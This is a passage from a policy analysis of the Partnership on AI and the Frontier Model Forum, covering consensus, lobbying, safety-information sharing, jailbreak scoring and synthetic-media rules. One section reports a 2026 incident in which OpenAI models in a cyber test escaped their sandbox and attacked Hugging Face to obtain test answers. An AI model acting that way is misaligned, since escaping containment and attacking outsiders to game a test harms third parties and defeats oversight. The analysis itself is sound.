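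The Partnership's report differs from EFF's demands where EFF was strictest. EFF wanted judges to use the scores only to choose conditions of release, never to decide whether to detain someone, while the Partnership's general principle was that judges should not detain people on the scores alone. EFF also wanted the tools to ignore arrests that did not lead to a conviction, whereas the Partnership discussed statistical corrections for biased arrest data. These differences are roughly what Ito meant by watering down, though most of EFF's demands have close counterparts in the report.

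Other partners also took public positions separately from the Partnership. Upturn and AI Now signed a coalition comment on California's proposed court rules (AI Now Institute, *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40*, 2018). The coalition warned in a press release that the rules could worsen racial disparities (The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, *Civil Rights, Digital, Community Groups Raise Serious Concerns About California Proposed Rules*, 2018). Human Rights Watch (2018) objected both to using the tools to decide who could be released and to the wide discretion that S.B. 10 gave judges.

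The Partnership's report quotes the coalition's argument that a score shows only that a defendant resembles a higher-risk group, not that this person needs to be in jail. It also quotes Human Rights Watch's proposal to give most people accused of minor offences a citation instead of arresting them, and to hold a full hearing before detaining anyone accused of a serious crime. Readers can therefore find the strongest objections through the report, which is more than most consensus documents offer.

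The report records the content of members' dissent well but does not identify the dissenters. It notes that "some" members thought the tools beyond repair, but not whether these were rights groups, universities or companies. It names no contributor and warns against attributing its views to any particular member. The press release quotes three people. Logan Koepke of Upturn said that, to his group's knowledge, no jurisdiction in the country was close to meeting the requirements. Alice Xiang of the Partnership's staff warned that the tools might entrench inequality. Andi Peng of Microsoft Research spoke only of the need for guidelines on algorithmic decisions in general, and did not mention detention.

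Without the contributors' names, the near-unanimity is hard to interpret. Partners chose which working groups to join, so people already worried about fairness were probably more likely to contribute. *Democratising AI* raised this problem of self-selection about participatory bodies in general. Here it weakens the Partnership's claim to report the widely held views of the whole AI research community. The finding would be more impressive if a dozen contributors were companies than if all were academics and rights groups, who may have agreed from the start.

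The Partnership has since become somewhat more open. The MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI* names the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic, Google and IBM among the organisations that worked on the Partnership's guidance for releasing large AI models, but these names do not show what each organisation wanted. The Partnership could protect individuals and still publish a short note with each report on how many companies and non-profits objected to each main recommendation and why.

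### A conclusion that cost the funders little

Ochigame's best argument is that the major companies in the Partnership could accept criticism of pretrial risk tools without losing sales. None of them sold the tools, because the market was small and the technology too controversial. The Partnership took no position on facial recognition, which Amazon and Microsoft did sell. Its later objection to a risk tool in federal prisons also concerned a government's system rather than a founding company's product.

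The case shows that partners can reach a critical conclusion about someone else's technology, but it gives no evidence that they could do so about their own. The discussion of risk assessment may still have been sincere, since people often reason best when they have no money at stake, and a company with nothing to sell may be open to persuasion.

The report might have been worse for the companies if the Partnership had applied its reasoning beyond criminal justice. The report said that governments should not use tools whose makers rely on trade secrets to prevent scrutiny, and that researchers should have access to the data and models. A job applicant rejected by a commercial screening tool could fairly ask for something similar. There are good reasons to limit these demands to criminal justice, where the stakes are higher and the state is responsible for the decision, but the limit is also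 convenient for companies that sell automated decisions to private customers.

Ochigame also distinguishes between leaving a technology to voluntary principles, requiring technical adjustments that barely affect profits, and restricting or banning its use. On this view, technology companies support the first two and oppose the third. The Partnership's report doesn't fully fit the theory, since one of its two options was to stop using the tools to detain people. A clear counterexample would be a similar recommendation about a product that a founder sells.

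### What participants say

Gombert and Ruehle argued that participants' beliefs about one another are good evidence of deliberation. In *Regulating Reality*, Leibowicz (2025) collected such beliefs from 13 people whose organisations had taken part in Facebook's deepfake-detection contest, which the Partnership helped govern, or in the Partnership's framework on synthetic media. Seven worked in industry, three in the media and three in civil society.

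A civil-society participant said that the Partnership ultimately had a financial interest in keeping Facebook happy, but that there was "just enough distance" between them. This person thought the Partnership would lose its purpose if it did too much for industry. Another said that early and continuing conversations let people stretch their institutions' positions. A media participant said that once trust had built up, people could solve problems instead of defending corporate positions. An industry participant was more pessimistic, describing participants as defensive and intent on protecting their commercial interests.

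Leibowicz, a Partnership employee, led its work on both projects. Several people she approached declined because of constraints from their employers. She discloses her position and acknowledges that participants were probably inclined to value this kind of work. The interviews are still useful, because a public relations exercise would be unlikely to include the remark about Facebook. They suggest that people sometimes speak frankly and think beyond their employers' instructions, but Leibowicz gives no example of a company that gave up a position after losing an argument.

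The Partnership merits a 1 for consensual orientation on the scale from 0 to 3. The pretrial report records disagreement, and the text changed after criticism. A 2 would require at least one documented case in which a company accepted a conclusion against its own interests because of another partner's reasons.

### The promise not to lobby

In 2016 the founders said that the Partnership did not intend to lobby "government or other policymaking bodies", as Parloff reported. *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018), the executive director's statement to Congress, states that the Partnership was not a lobbying organisation but meant to be a resource for policymakers. Seven months later, according to The Intercept, her staff told academic members that they saw "room to impact this legislation" in California.

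A statement to the Judicial Council was probably not lobbying under the narrow definition in the tax rules for charities, which generally doesn't cover rules made by courts. But the Council is plainly a policymaking body, so the plan is hard to reconcile with the 2016 wording.

The Partnership has since made policy work a regular part of what it does. Its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) describes engaging policymakers to turn its ideas into lasting change. A 14-member Policy Steering Committee has guided this work since October 2023. The MacArthur Foundation, which has given the Partnership $2.6 million since 2017, reports that the Partnership has supplied evidence to the US Federal Trade Commission, the US standards institute NIST and the OECD, among others. In February 2026 the Partnership called on policymakers to protect privacy rights, according to its *Announcements*.

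The clearest example is the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool, written by independent experts, that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, the Partnership says it contributed to all four working groups, commented in writing on several drafts, and saw most of its recommendations reflected in the final text. This is weak evidence of the Partnership's own influence, because the process had nearly 1,000 participants and many others may have asked for the same things.

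This is an attempt to influence policy in the ordinary sense, and the 2016 promise no longer describes what the Partnership does. That is not necessarily a fault, because a body that brings affected people's arguments to a regulator is doing something useful. It matters more whether the Partnership asks for rules that its corporate donors would rather avoid.

The Partnership did deliberate about values on the EU code, at least to some extent. It welcomed the requirement for outside evaluation of some models and asked for more detailed guidance on it, including legal protection for the evaluators, and on what companies should tell the public about their models. Google, one of the Partnership's founders, took a different tone in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, agreeing to sign but worrying that the Act and the code would slow the development and use of AI in Europe.

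Google's complaint was general and does not show that it opposed these requests. Still, the Partnership publicly asked for additions to a code that one of its founders already considered a possible burden. This is better evidence of independence than the report on pretrial tools, because the code applies to products that several corporate partners sell.

Other requests suit both companies and the public. The Partnership wants different governments' rules on documentation and on the most powerful models to fit together. If one document satisfies several regulators, developers save money and researchers can compare models more easily. But harmonised rules can be strict or lax, and partners may well disagree about which they should be. In its post on the EU code, the Partnership acknowledged that views differed on the final terms, but did not say whose or how. It could publish the names of the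 partners that supported or opposed each submission, instead of promising not to lobby.

### Inclusion, labour and business use of AI

In its early years the Partnership shared control over its agenda sensibly. Lyons told Congress that partners chose which working groups to join, and that one company and one non-profit jointly chaired each group. The board now decides overall strategy, and companies hold about half its seats, so they can influence which value questions reach a steering committee.

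Of the Partnership's programmes, the one on enterprise AI (the use of AI inside businesses and other organisations) has the agenda that most clearly reflects companies' needs. The Partnership launched it in April 2025 to guide organisations in adopting AI responsibly. The programme's main report covers the challenges and opportunities of adoption, and in February 2026 the Partnership announced a forum on enterprise AI with the bank JPMorganChase. According to the Partnership, the chief ethics officer of Salesforce, a business software company, called the programme's steering committee a "community of practice". That phrase fairly describes useful coordination, but the programme is based on the assumption that businesses will adopt AI and need to do it well, which leaves little room for an employee or customer who thinks a particular use should not go ahead.

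Corporate money can also influence the agenda more directly, even though the Partnership does not earmark its primary corporate funding. In December 2024 it announced a fund with Microsoft to support a new group of AI experts. The experts may reach their conclusions entirely independently, but a company that helps to pay for a group has a say in which groups exist.

In a report on workers and transparency, the Partnership argued that disclosures about AI largely omit AI's effects on workers. It wanted workers to be a topic of these disclosures, an audience for them and participants in producing them. Companies had no obvious need for this concern to be raised, and employers might find it inconvenient, so the report is a modest sign that the Partnership's work can go against companies' interests. But the report concerns what workers should know and discuss, rather than what an employer may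 do to them.

The difference would matter to call-centre staff whose employer wants software to score their tone of voice. Under the Partnership's approach, the employer should tell them about the software and involve them in the discussion. But advice about transparency does not settle whether the employer may go ahead if staff still object after hearing its case.

The Partnership on AI's guidance on inclusion also responds to disagreement with advice on procedure. Its earlier white paper, *Making AI Inclusive*, identified confusion over the meaning and goals of inclusion as a central obstacle and said that the field must first agree on basic premises. It then offered four principles for engaging people ethically. The Partnership's April 2025 guidance helps technology developers involve the public. The same advice on running a respectful meeting could be followed by someone who thinks inclusion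 means improving a product with users' advice and by someone who thinks it means letting a community refuse the product.

A similar conflict arises over demographic data. A company cannot check whether its system treats Black applicants worse unless it knows which applicants are Black, but people may have good reasons not to trust it with that information. The Partnership's guidelines address the problem by involving affected people in decisions about the data. This is probably better than a single rule for every country and product, but it leaves open who should prevail when the company and the applicants disagree.

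Political CSR theory offers a respectable defence of advice about process. Habermas judges rules by how people make them, so a body that teaches companies to consult affected people is following the theory. The weakness is that the company chooses whom to invite, pays for the meeting and decides what to do afterwards. The Partnership could instead hold the debate among its own partners, where a rights group can answer a company as a fellow member, and then publish where they agreed and disagreed.

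The 2019 report shows that the Partnership can do this and still state a substantive limit. Its principle that no court should detain someone on a score alone could clearly extend to work, where it would bar employers from dismissing someone on a score alone, without hearing from them first. Every corporate partner is an employer, and some sell software to other employers, so their agreement to such a rule would be much better evidence of deliberation than another guide to consultation.

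## What the Frontier Model Forum coordinates among its members

The Frontier Model Forum's most concrete joint activity is an exchange of confidential safety information among six competitors. Unlike the Partnership on AI, the Forum has never claimed to be a place where companies and their critics argue about values. Exchanging this information needs little further justification if it protects the public from a danger everyone recognises, but it needs more if it also protects the companies' profits or if the companies decide among themselves which dangers matter.

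### The information-sharing agreement

In March 2025 all the member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share information about dangers specific to frontier AI. The Forum set out what it covers in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model or its safeguards. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
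- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A firm might warn the others about a method of attack or a suspected attacker.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

The Forum had spent about a year working with the companies' experts and lawyers on what rivals could safely tell one another. In a smaller effort, it had also briefed researchers at other member firms on jailbreaks Anthropic had published and on OpenAI's misuse reports. Because sharing is voluntary, a firm that finds a serious flaw can still keep it to itself.

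Only member firms receive the information. The Forum's original task was much broader. According to its page *FMF Information Sharing*, it was to set up a secure channel between industry, civil society and government. Meserole, the Forum's director, told Congress in June 2026 that many developers also have their own voluntary channels to US agencies, so governments may still be informed, but civil society has no obvious equivalent.

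In February 2026 the Forum reported in its *Progress Update* that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, such as a question about how a virus spreads, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The update gives no figures, so an outsider cannot tell how many items the firms exchanged or whether one company supplied most of them.

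The Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses of the shared information, including threat detection, model testing and safety research, and limits them to making AI safer and more secure. Without that limit, a company could use what it learned about a rival's weaknesses to improve its own product, and the rival would stop sharing. The Forum wrote that the first year had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but it gave no example.

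The exchange has probably achieved something, because a jailbreak that works on one model often works on others. The Forum plans to extend it, starting with a trial involving frontier companies outside its membership. In May 2026 the Forum was still only exploring how to share information with governments.

### The response to model copying

On 6 April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, the unauthorised copying of their models, by Chinese competitors. The Star's version of the story, *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026), reported that OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

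The companies have a commercial motive, since they worry that cheap imitations will take their customers. One anonymous source told Bloomberg that US officials estimate these imitations cost American labs billions of dollars in profit a year. In a memo to Congress, OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on what it and other American labs had developed.

They also have a security argument. The Forum said in its February 2026 brief *Adversarial Distillation* that the copies may lack the original's safeguards, and Meserole told Congress that hostile governments could use such copies against the United States. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that companies' own defences are necessary but insufficient, partly because some copied models could have military uses. Just Security, a law and policy website,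 distinguishes protecting American firms from the government's own interest in keeping these capabilities out of Chinese military and intelligence systems.

The security argument is good, but the Forum's definition of the problem does not follow it closely. The Forum counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under a permissive licence for an open model. It says adversarial distillation often breaks the developer's terms of use. The definition therefore depends heavily on permission, which companies have commercial reasons to give or refuse. Toner (2026), who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, made a related point in written testimony to a US Senate committee. She wrote that distillation by researchers is largely accepted so long as they are not trying to build a commercial competitor.

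Two hypothetical cases show the difference between protecting public safety and preventing unauthorised copying. Suppose a European company copies an American model in breach of its terms, adds equally strong safeguards and keeps the copy on its own servers. The American company loses money, but the public is hardly less safe. Now suppose a hobbyist distils a powerful open model under a permissive licence and releases the copy without any safeguards. No company has grounds for complaint, although the copy may be dangerous. Under a policy concerned only with public safety, the hobbyist's copy would be the higher priority, while a policy based on permission would target the European company's.

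The limits on how members may use shared information do not fully solve this. Information about a group of accounts used for copying could count as a threat under the 2025 agreement, and blocking those accounts protects both the public and the company's revenue. The Bloomberg report doesn't make clear whether the three companies shared the information under that agreement or under separate terms.

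The timing of the companies' warnings about distillation suggests that their interests were at least closely aligned. Google and OpenAI published theirs on 12 February 2026, and Anthropic followed on 23 February, the day the Forum published its brief. This doesn't prove a joint campaign, but the brief restated the members' complaint as a general problem of AI security, and Meserole later cited all three companies' documents in his testimony.

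The Forum's actions when safety and profit diverge would be better evidence of its purpose. For example, it could warn a rival outside the Forum that someone was copying the rival's model, or raise concerns about an unsafe copy made with a member's permission. Until there are such examples, it is reasonable to accept that the security purpose is real, but not to treat the Forum as a neutral adviser on how tightly governments should restrict distillation.

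### Joint positions and the promise not to lobby

By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum had published five comments to US government bodies and one testimony to Congress.

| Date | Addressed to | Main positions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | NIST, on misuse of powerful models | Compare a model's risk with that of existing tools; balance openness about safety tests against the danger of helping attackers |
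| December 2024 | US AI Safety Institute, on chemical and biological models | Early views on how general-purpose and specialised models interact |
| March 2025 | White House science office, on the AI Action Plan | Voluntary government testing before and after release; American leadership on international standards |
| September 2025 | NIST, on a standard for testing AI | Separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models, drawing on the Forum's own reports |
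| March 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, on AI agents | Support for voluntary security guidelines and more research on attacks against agents |
| June 2026 | House subcommittee on cybersecurity | Strengthen existing information channels instead of creating new ones; clarify competition and export-control law |

These are joint positions in a fairly strong sense. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) told NIST that its comments were based on "areas of consensus", and its later letter on testing also referred to a consensus reached through its technical reports. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) was more tentative in its letter on chemical and biological models, where it presented its feedback as initial viewpoints.

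Some of the Forum's positions are convenient for its members. Its *FMF Response* (2025) on the Action Plan supported voluntary programmes in which government experts test models. Its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) asked NIST to draw on the Forum's own reports and to pass the result to an international standards committee. If NIST agreed, a practice that six companies developed together could become the standard for developers everywhere.

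The Forum's positions aren't purely self-serving. It also asked the government to invest in its own ability to test models, including at national laboratories, and one of the reports it recommended to NIST is about assessment by outsiders. A company that wanted only to avoid scrutiny would probably not ask for better-equipped testers, even if it preferred testing to be voluntary.

The Frontier Model Forum says that it provides public benefits and "does not engage in lobbying". If lobbying means trying to influence legislation, the five comments are consistent with that statement, because they concern guidance, standards and an administration's plan. Meserole's testimony is harder to reconcile with it. He told the subcommittee that he would refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures", then recommended that policymakers build on existing channels instead of setting up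 new ones and clarify what competitors may share. He also asked for clarity on when the public could see information that companies voluntarily give to agencies. None of these recommendations names a bill, but they are about policy, and a member of Congress would naturally understand them that way.

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum also argues that any duty to report incidents should be precisely defined, with input from those who would have to report, and should set a deadline that leaves time for analysis. It warns governments against making participation in a sharing scheme trigger a duty to report. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. A company that expects a fine for every disclosure will disclose less, but six competitors could then know about a danger while the regulator does not, unless the danger separately meets the reporting threshold.

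The Forum publishes its comments in full and identifies itself as industry-supported, so calling all this lobbying would add little. A public agency can reject its requests and other organisations can submit the opposite view, whereas a private campaign would be much harder to answer. Still, the statement about lobbying does not mean that the Forum stays out of policy debates.

### How values enter the technical work

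The Forum's focus on weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks is a choice about values. None of the 24 briefs, technical reports and research updates it had listed by September 2026 has a title about discrimination, jobs or surveillance.

The Forum's members have a reason to start with the risks they agree on. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Forum noted that each member has published a safety framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum also has to specialise because its budget is only a few million dollars, and a biologist who can assess a pandemic risk may know nothing about hiring software.

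Scale alone, however, doesn't explain the boundary. If AI systems screen ten million job applications and wrongly reject 1% of them because of bias, they harm 100,000 people. Most people would still consider a deliberately caused epidemic worse, because it kills and cannot be undone. That is a defensible judgement about which harms deserve the industry's joint attention, but it isn't a technical finding, and people who have lost work to a biased system might reasonably disagree.

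The exchange also involves surveillance indirectly, since members may share information about potential "threat actors" and use shared information to profile them. Many methods of distillation look like ordinary use. The Forum notes that someone extracting a model's reasoning may ask it to explain its steps on hard scientific problems, which students and researchers also do. A company could therefore mistake a researcher for an attacker and pass the warning to five other companies. The Forum's descriptions of the agreement mention protections for intellectual property and compliance with competition law, but no way for a wrongly suspected user to appeal.

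#### What counts as an acceptable risk

In its comments to NIST, the Forum favours judging the most serious threats by marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with other tools. If a search engine gives the same dangerous answer, a chatbot that repeats it adds little danger. This is usually the right comparison for a single decision about a single model, because withholding something everyone already has doesn't make anyone safer.

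Small increases in risk can add up when companies repeatedly compare new models with existing tools. Suppose someone trying to build a weapon has a 2 in 1,000 chance of success with existing tools, and companies accept any model that adds no more than 1 in 1,000. The first new model raises the chance to 3 in 1,000 and passes. A year later it is one of the existing tools, so a rival's model that raises the chance to 4 in 1,000 also passes. After five such releases the chance is 7 in 1,000, three and a half times what it was, although every company kept to the limit.

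Companies could prevent this by fixing the baseline to a particular date or by also setting a ceiling on total risk. Either solution requires someone to decide how much danger the public should accept in return for better AI. The Forum's members have a stake in that decision because they build many of the tools that will make up the next baseline.

In a footnote to its 2024 comment on misuse, the Forum said that absolute risk may be more appropriate than marginal risk where AI could harm society. It suggested that whether a system is biased at all matters more than whether it is more biased than the alternatives. This is sensible, but one could just as naturally ask how dangerous a weapons-related capability is in absolute terms. The choice between the two standards depends on what people are entitled to expect, and more data would not settle it.

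The Forum's November 2026 scale for rating jailbreaks includes similar judgements. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compared it to CVSS, the standard public scale for flaws in ordinary software. In its announcement of the scale, the Forum quoted Anthropic's head of public affairs, who thanked the security experts "across member companies" who had put it together.

Anthropic had earlier published a draft scale of its own. It adds up scores for four things: how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers can discover it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it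 would have been severe, but the same behaviour now scores zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak scores highest for capability gain if it produces expert-quality work or greatly speeds up experts, and lower if it helps only novices. That makes sense if the worst outcome is a highly skilled attack on a power grid. But Meserole warned Congress that unskilled criminals were already profiting from AI, and that small water companies, hospitals and local governments were especially exposed. A town whose clinic loses its records to an amateur may think the scale undervalues its problem. The scores for breadth and ease of use partly compensate for this, though a town and a software company could disagree about how much weight those scores should have.

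#### Who sees the results

In a 2024 comment, the Forum warned NIST about "excessive transparency" in safety tests. Publishing the tests in full could help attackers, and the questions could end up in future models' training data, so that those models would score well without being safe. The Forum suggested that a company might publish some test prompts and keep the rest hidden.

This is a reasonable compromise, but it matters who picks the published prompts. A company can pick only those its model handled well. If an independent evaluator drew them at random instead, readers would get a fair sample and attackers would learn no more.

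The Forum also asked NIST to explain which outside experts developers should consult and whether NIST meant scientists in particular. For biological threats, the Forum recommended microbiologists, virologists and others with doctorates and laboratory experience. They are the right people to ask whether a novice could grow a virus with a model's help, but they have no special authority on how much extra risk a city should bear. A public-health official who would have to manage the outbreak has at least as good a claim to help decide that.

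### Whether outsiders could contest these choices

Outsiders have the best chance of contesting the Forum's positions when the Forum submits them to a public agency. Anyone could have told NIST that marginal risk was the wrong standard, and NIST did not have to side with the Forum. Public comments have this advantage over private standards, though a rights group with two policy staff can't match the technical resources of six large companies.

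Outsiders have fewer openings to influence the Forum's own documents. The Forum has invited comments on the jailbreak scale but keeps the final decision for itself and its members. Its published record shows no public consultation on its scope, and its publications list does not include the information-sharing agreement.

Researchers who find jailbreaks have a similar problem with individual companies. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen but dispute how serious a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee any action. He leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these developers before release, so less established critics probably fare worse. A common scale could help researchers by giving them a definition to cite when a company plays down their findings. It could also hurt them, since a company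 could answer that the jailbreak scores low on a scale they had no vote on.

The Forum merits a 1 for transparency on the scale from 0 to 3. It publishes its positions and the general terms of the agreement, but no figures on what members share or account of their disagreements. Its score for consensual orientation should be "unknown" because the Forum reports a consensus among its members, but nothing public shows whether any of them were persuaded to join it.

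### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, models from OpenAI, a Forum member, caused the kind of incident that the Forum exists to help prevent. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien reconstruct it in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI had reduced some safeguards to test how well its models could carry out cyberattacks in a supposedly isolated environment. Around 9 July, the models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might hold the answers to the test, and attacked its systems from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face stopped the attack, but OpenAI didn't find evidence of the escape until 18 or 19 July.

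The Forum had warned about dangers of this general type. Its March 2026 *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* listed "rogue action" and unsafe configuration among the four main security concerns for AI agents. It focused mostly on agents that outsiders manipulate, but also noted that agents could behave in ways nobody had programmed.

The Forum has no documented role in the response. Covino and colleagues do not mention it, and no title on the Forum's publications list as of September concerns the break-in. Members may well have exchanged warnings privately, since the agreement covers both exploitable flaws and models that act autonomously, but the public has no way of knowing whether any such warnings helped.

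The public learned of the incident from the two companies. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI said five days later that its own models had carried it out, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Toner told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI should release far more detail so that others could learn from it. On 30 July, after Anthropic had also disclosed security incidents, a coalition of AI policy and safety groups asked the US government for an independent investigation, MeriTalk reported.

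Covino and colleagues think the break-in probably fell below the thresholds in state laws that require AI companies to report incidents. Two months earlier, the Forum had warned that broad definitions would overwhelm regulators with unimportant reports. But a precise definition need not be narrow. A rule that developers must report whenever their model breaks into somebody else's system would meet the Forum's demand for precision, would produce few reports and would have covered this case. The Forum's brief does not propose such a rule.

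Covino and colleagues recommend a new exchange of the main model developers and cloud companies to detect and disrupt AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Most of the Forum's members would belong to it, which suggests either that the Forum's existing channel is not well enough known or that policy analysts want something different. Meserole had argued the previous month that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting again. That may be true, but the relationships he described did not include the company that OpenAI's models attacked.

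### How far the case for a closed exchange reaches

The need to keep dangerous information secret is the strongest defence of the Forum's arrangement. Being affected by a danger does not give someone a right to learn a working jailbreak or the details of a dangerous biological capability.

This justifies hiding the contents of a warning, but not every fact about the exchange. The Forum could publish how many warnings members sent in a year, how many led to a change and how long the changes took, without helping an attacker. If it feared the totals would embarrass a particular firm, it could combine the figures for all six. Outsiders could then check the statement that results are "promising".

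A small group that can act without public consultation is useful because it is fast. The Hugging Face case shows the limit of this advantage, because the organisation that most needed information was outside the group. Members can also share only what they know, and OpenAI could not have warned anyone in time because it had not noticed the escape.

Decisions made inside the channel can also harm the people excluded from it. Hugging Face reported that the safeguards on leading commercial models hindered its own defence during the attack. Anthropic openly says that it blocks many harmless requests as a "safety margin" so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Companies have good reason to keep the exact settings secret, but they could still ask hospitals, small software firms and other defenders how many wrongly blocked requests they can tolerate, since this needn't reveal how to get around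 the safeguards.

The Forum also argues that companies will share less if they fear regulators, lawsuits or rivals. This is probably true, and it is a good reason to have a channel in which engineers can admit mistakes early, but not to leave government out altogether. An agency could receive summaries and agree not to penalise companies for what they volunteer, while companies would have a separate duty to report serious incidents. This arrangement would fit well with the Forum's own distinction between sharing and reporting.

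Competition law partly justifies keeping the exchange narrow. Rivals who discuss security can easily drift into prices, customers or release dates, so strict limits on what they share protect both consumers and the companies. But these limits concern what competitors tell each other, so they are a poor reason to refuse an independent observer. An observer bound by confidentiality could confirm that the discussions stayed within the rules.

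An independent check is most needed in the work on distillation, where Meserole testified that clearer legal guidance would be especially valuable. When three of the companies cooperate against companies that sell similar models for less, their customers may be safer but may also pay more, whereas jailbreak warnings shared among six companies help customers without hurting any competitor. The companies have a fair case for stopping copies that break their terms and lack safeguards, but someone who doesn't share in their profits should be able to check that they target only those copies.

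## Whether the outputs bind the members

How far a document binds a company depends on what the company has promised, who checks, and what a breach costs. There are five steps from weak to strong:

- With advice, a body recommends a practice, and a company can ignore it without breaking its word.
- With a public pledge, the company promises to follow the practice and risks its reputation if someone catches it doing otherwise.
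- With a duty to report, the company must also describe what it has done, though it usually chooses what to describe.
- With an outside audit, somebody the company doesn't control compares its description with the facts.
- With a penalty or expulsion, a company that fails the check loses money or its membership.

One possible rule is that image generators should put a hidden marker in every picture they produce. If the rule is only advice, a company can leave the marker out without explaining why. If the company has pledged to follow the rule, a journalist who finds an unmarked picture can accuse it of breaking a promise. Under a duty to report, the company would have to state how many of its pictures carry the marker. An auditor would then test that number on a sample, and only at that step would a bad result have consequences beyond embarrassment.

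Most of the guidance from the Partnership on AI and the Frontier Model Forum is advice, and none of it requires members to do more than report.

### The Partnership's tenets and its synthetic media framework

The Partnership on AI's founding *Tenets* are a public pledge, and in its 2025 annual report the Partnership credits its partners with helping it to uphold them. But the pledge doesn't restrict members much, because they promised only to try to respect the interests of everyone AI may affect, and nobody could show that a company had failed to try.

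*PAI’s Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media*, from the Partnership on AI, is the most demanding document either body has produced. It is a framework for pictures, sound and video that software has generated or altered. The Partnership drafted it between January 2022 and January 2023 with more than 50 organisations, including start-ups, social media platforms, news organisations and human rights groups. A steering committee and a working group each met every two weeks, and the public could send comments. The Partnership limited the role of policymakers and described itself as the "primary arbiter" of the wording. Its staff therefore made the final decision on the text, and no single company could veto a sentence, but a company that disliked the result could choose not to sign.

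The framework contains separate advice for three groups:

- Companies that build the tools should make "best efforts" to embed signs of synthetic origin, such as watermarks or data attached to the file.
- People who create synthetic media should disclose it and explain how they got consent from anyone it depicts, with an exception for reasonable artistic or satirical uses.
- Publishers and platforms should label other people's synthetic content when they confidently detect it.

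The Partnership asks toolmakers and platforms to publish their policies on synthetic media, and anyone can quickly check whether a policy exists. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company made its best efforts, or how confident its staff were that a video was fake.

Ten organisations supported the framework at its launch in February 2023. Meedan, a non-profit that makes fact-checking software and later became a supporter, lists them as Adobe, the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Bumble, OpenAI, TikTok, WITNESS, Synthesia, D-ID and Respeecher. Google, Meta and Microsoft were among those that joined later, bringing the total to 18. Seven of the 18, including TikTok and Bumble, are not on the Partnership's 2025 list of partners, so the framework reached some companies that the Partnership had not. The other 11 make up only 8% of the Partnership's 141 partners. Many partners have no synthetic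 media to label, so the low share is not in itself a serious failing. However, Amazon and Apple, two of the Partnership's founding companies, are not supporters, although both offer software that generates images.

Supporters agreed to join a group that shares experience, attend one or two meetings in 2023 and contribute a case study every year. This duty to report worked well in one respect, because all 18 submitted a case, ten in March 2024, five in November 2024 and three in 2025, in what the Partnership called the final round. But the framework's website lists only one case for each supporter. If the ten launch supporters had reported yearly, they would have produced at least 20 cases by early 2025 instead of ten.

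The cases show much more about how organisations reason than about whether they comply. CBC News explained why it decided against using AI to hide a source's identity, while the BBC described swapping faces to make interviewees anonymous. But each organisation wrote about a challenge it had faced, so a company that labelled one product carefully and neglected three others could write only about the product it had labelled.

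The Partnership has said it will not audit or certify anybody, and it compares the framework to "a constitution, not a set of laws". The comparison doesn't quite fit, since courts in many countries enforce the constitution above every other law. The Partnership seems to have meant a set of values that it can revise as the technology changes.

*Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025) draws recommendations for the Partnership from all 18 cases and groups them under seven themes. These include giving viewers more context than a "made with AI" label, teaching people how to interpret such labels before they see them, and seeking consent even when someone's likeness is already public. The paper describes the cases as a limited sample and does not report how many supporters followed the framework. It recommends that organisations publish regular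 compliance reports and consider outside verification for high-stakes uses. The Partnership could apply both recommendations to its own framework.

The cases also showed a limit of the framework. Researchers at Stanford found that labels have little effect on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A label corrects a false belief, but the harm to a child whose image someone has used doesn't depend on whether viewers think the picture is real. The child-safety group Thorn wrote about preventing models from producing such material. Leibowicz and Cardona's recommendations include removing it from training data and setting up dedicated response teams, so the Partnership's advice did improve with experience.

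### Whether any product changed

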